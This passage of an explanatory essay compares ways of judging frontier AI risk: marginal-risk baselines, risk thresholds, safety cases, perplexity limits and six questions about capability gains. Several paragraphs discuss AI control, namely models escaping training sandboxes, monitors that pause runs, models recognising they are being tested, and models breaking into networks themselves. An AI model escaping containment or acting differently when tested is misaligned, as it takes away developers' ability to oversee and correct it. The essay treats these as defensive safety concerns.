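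1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For phishing, this means comparing an AI-written email with one a criminal could write himself, after email filters have screened both. Showing that a model can write a convincing email completes only part of the fourth step.

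Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence that open models had yet added to the risk from automated discovery of software flaws. They found that open image models had clearly worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people. Their conclusion about software flaws fit the models of the time, but it provides little evidence about models that can take over a simulated company network. Analysts have to repeat the assessment as models improve.

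The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the annual chance of some attack is 1% if nobody has a certain kind of model and 2% if at least one company offers it. Five companies release equally capable models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not lower the risk, yet together they have doubled it. An analyst who compares each model only with its rivals will miss this increase.

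A fixed baseline avoids that mistake. OpenAI's 2025 definition of High in biology, for example, compares the help a model provides with what people could get from the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can make a release look more harmful than it is, because attackers may already have an equally good open-weight model. A regulator therefore needs a fixed baseline to judge how much danger AI has added overall, and a comparison with currently available tools to predict what restricting one more model would achieve.

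### Risk thresholds

A government could instead set a limit on risk itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) examine this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Other industries already use it. Aviation regulators, for example, expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. A risk threshold would let a developer release a much more capable model if better safeguards kept the risk below the limit. It would also account for price cuts, which capability thresholds usually miss.

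The difficulty is supplying the probabilities. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that something goes wrong less often than a rate *p* takes about

*3 / p*

independent trials without a failure. A limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years would therefore require 30,000 uneventful years. Aircraft engineers can avoid such a wait by testing components separately and combining the results. For AI, the failures may share a cause, and attackers change their methods when a defence works.

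Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a government will accept at most an extra 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a biological attack. If it expects 20 serious attempts a year, a model may raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. If it expects only two attempts, the permitted increase is 1 in 20,000. The threshold therefore varies tenfold with the number of attempts, which the government doesn't know. The calculation is still worth doing because it lets officials see that they disagree about the number of attempts, even though they may agree about the model.

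### Safety cases

Thresholds usually require somebody to find evidence of danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Deciding what is "acceptably safe" still requires a judgement about how much risk to accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing an unacceptable risk.

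A developer might claim that a model will not damage outside computers during training. The developer could argue that the model has no route to the internet and that monitors would stop it if it found one, and support both points with test results. When the model improves, reviewers can ask which parts of the argument depended on the old model's weakness. Isolation from the internet, for example, is good evidence of safety only if the improved model cannot get around it.

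OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommended measures include using partly trained versions of a new model to attack the sandbox that will hold it, to check whether containment still works. OpenAI also recommends that developers store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically.

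Those guidelines covered only training by reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model. As access widens, the case that the model is safe has to depend more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its standards required more time, so its reviews can delay a release.

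Anthropic had earlier planned something similar for misalignment. Its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a fire on a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a familiar series of models. Outside reviewers with the power to reject the case would reduce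 the risk of this mistake, but OpenAI's November account describes review mainly by its own staff and a board committee.

### Perplexity as a measure of pace

A pace measure is meant to show how quickly AI is advancing, and so how long people have to prepare. The simplest one might be how long the best model keeps its lead. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4 led for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. But leads can shrink because more companies are competing, even if the field as a whole isn't advancing any faster.

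OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that developers could use before a model has learned to answer questions or use tools. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with recorded probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*,

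*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose the recorded probabilities are 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, which means that the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower is better.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At around 0.76, models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token was 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

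Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 to have further transformative capabilities. Pachocki says he does not know what those will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no initial limit or date.

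The proposal has one advantage over compute limits. If a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, perplexity falls, so the gain is visible. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) favours perplexity over compute for this reason.

But perplexity is an average over all the text, so a drop in it doesn't show which skills improved. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to exploit a software flaw, and a new model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 10% to 90%. That lowers its log-perplexity by only about 0.0002. A regulator could not distinguish this change from ordinary improvements, such as better predictions of the names programmers choose.

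PYMNTS also reports that Google DeepMind researchers warn that low perplexity does not prove accuracy. For example, two models might each answer ten questions with two possible answers. One gives the right answer a 51% probability every time, so it gets all ten right with a log-perplexity of 0.67. The other gives the right answer a 99% probability nine times and 30% once. It gets one question wrong but has a lower log-perplexity, 0.13.

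Perplexity also ignores access and safeguards, so it could not distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what developers do after the initial training. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the limitations that Pachocki acknowledges, since letting a model reason in written steps greatly increases its capability without lowering the base model's perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On that reading, a limit set at about GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

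In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap with 19 open-weight reasoning models. He estimated how a model's score on Epoch AI's index depended on its release date and its base model's perplexity. With perplexity held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved. If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that they would, especially if a cap led developers to put all their effort into other methods.

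Log-perplexity also can't be compared directly between companies that split words into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a 25% probability as one token, its log-perplexity for that word is 1.39. If the developer splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each 50%, the log-perplexity is 0.69, even though the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit would treat Anthropic unfairly. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy.

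Deliberate evasion would be harder to correct. Ivanov notes that a model could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite perplexity if it never output the letter Z. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post says that limiting finished models would let an overhang of better methods build up, and he would cap compute instead.

Developers could still use perplexity, combined with tests of finished models, to agree on when to slow down. But perplexity does little to help a government decide whether a particular release is dangerous.

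### Six questions to ask about a gain

None of these yardsticks covers the whole of risk. A claim that a gain adds risk should therefore answer six questions, and so should a claim that it does not:

1. By which route would the gain lead to harm?
2. Whose chance of success would change, and by how much?
3. What could the same people do with existing tools?
4. Who gains access?
5. Which safeguards change at the same time?
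6. What finding would show that the claim is wrong?

Three hypothetical announcements show how much the answers can differ. In the first, a company cuts the price of a model by 40%. In the second, a new model scores much higher in mathematics. In the third, a new model completes much longer hacking tasks.

| Question | 40% lower cost | Higher mathematics scores | Longer hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
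| Route to harm | More fraud, and more accidents from heavier use | Broken encryption or faster AI research | Break-ins by criminals or by the model itself |
| Change in success | None per attempt, but up to 67% more attempts for the same money | Unknown, and probably none for most users | Potentially large for people without a skilled team |
| Existing tools to compare | The cheapest model that is equally good | Published methods of attacking codes | Skilled hackers and the best open-weight models |
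| New access | People whom the old price kept out | Nobody, if the same customers get the new model | Depends on whether the company restricts it |
| Safeguards | Usually the same, though monitoring may cost less | Few aimed at mathematics | Classifiers, identity checks and containment |
| Evidence against added risk | Attempts do not rise after the price cut | No progress on codes, and no gain in other dangerous skills | No improvement against defended networks |

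**The price cut.** Training compute, perplexity and most capability thresholds would not register this change at all. Its effect depends on how much of an attacker's cost goes on AI. If that share is *s*, a fixed budget pays for

*1 / (1 − 0.4s)*

times as many attempts. A spammer who spends everything on AI gets 67% more. A criminal who spends a tenth of his money on it gets only 4% more, and an equally good model may already have been available for less.

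That estimate could still be too low. If a scam message costs 1 cent and earns 0.8 cents on average, nobody sends it for profit. If the cost falls to 0.6 cents, the scam becomes profitable, and criminals who sent none before may send millions. Someone who expects no added risk should therefore say in advance what evidence would count against that view. One such sign would be a rise in AI-assisted fraud after the price cut while similar fraud without AI stays level. Defenders' costs also fall, so victims' losses are a better measure than the number of scam messages.

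Most mathematics is of no use to an attacker. Encryption is the clearest exception, because common codes are secure only while certain mathematical problems remain hard. In December 2026 Mowshowitz reported that American security agencies had issued a statement on recent cryptographic advances. Eight large companies and the government were urging a rapid move to codes designed to resist quantum computers. He linked the news to AI's growing abilities but was still waiting for the situation to become clearer, so his report does not show that a mathematics score had predicted a threat.

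A company could test its claim of no added risk by giving the model weakened versions of encryption codes in use and checking whether it beats the best published attacks. The model's mathematics score might also indicate hacking skill, since Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's models improved sharply at both mathematics and cybersecurity once log-perplexity fell below 0.80. Testing hacking skill directly would give better evidence of it than the mathematics score does.

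The announcement about hacking tasks gives the strongest immediate reason to expect added risk, because the test resembles part of an attack. But if the company gives the model only to defenders, as Anthropic did under Project Glasswing, the gain could lower the risk in January. It could then raise the risk in July, once open-weight models had caught up, if many flaws remained unpatched.

Restricting access also doesn't prevent a model from breaking out during training, so the company needs a safety case showing that its sandbox can contain the new model, even if no criminal will ever use that model.

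People who say the jump adds risk could predict that the model will also do better against networks where staff and software watch for intruders. If it doesn't, its new skill may work mainly on undefended computers. People who say restricted access keeps the risk down could predict that hospitals and software maintainers will patch the flaws before an open-weight model reaches the same level. Investigators could check that prediction by counting how many flaws were still unpatched when an open-weight model reached that level.
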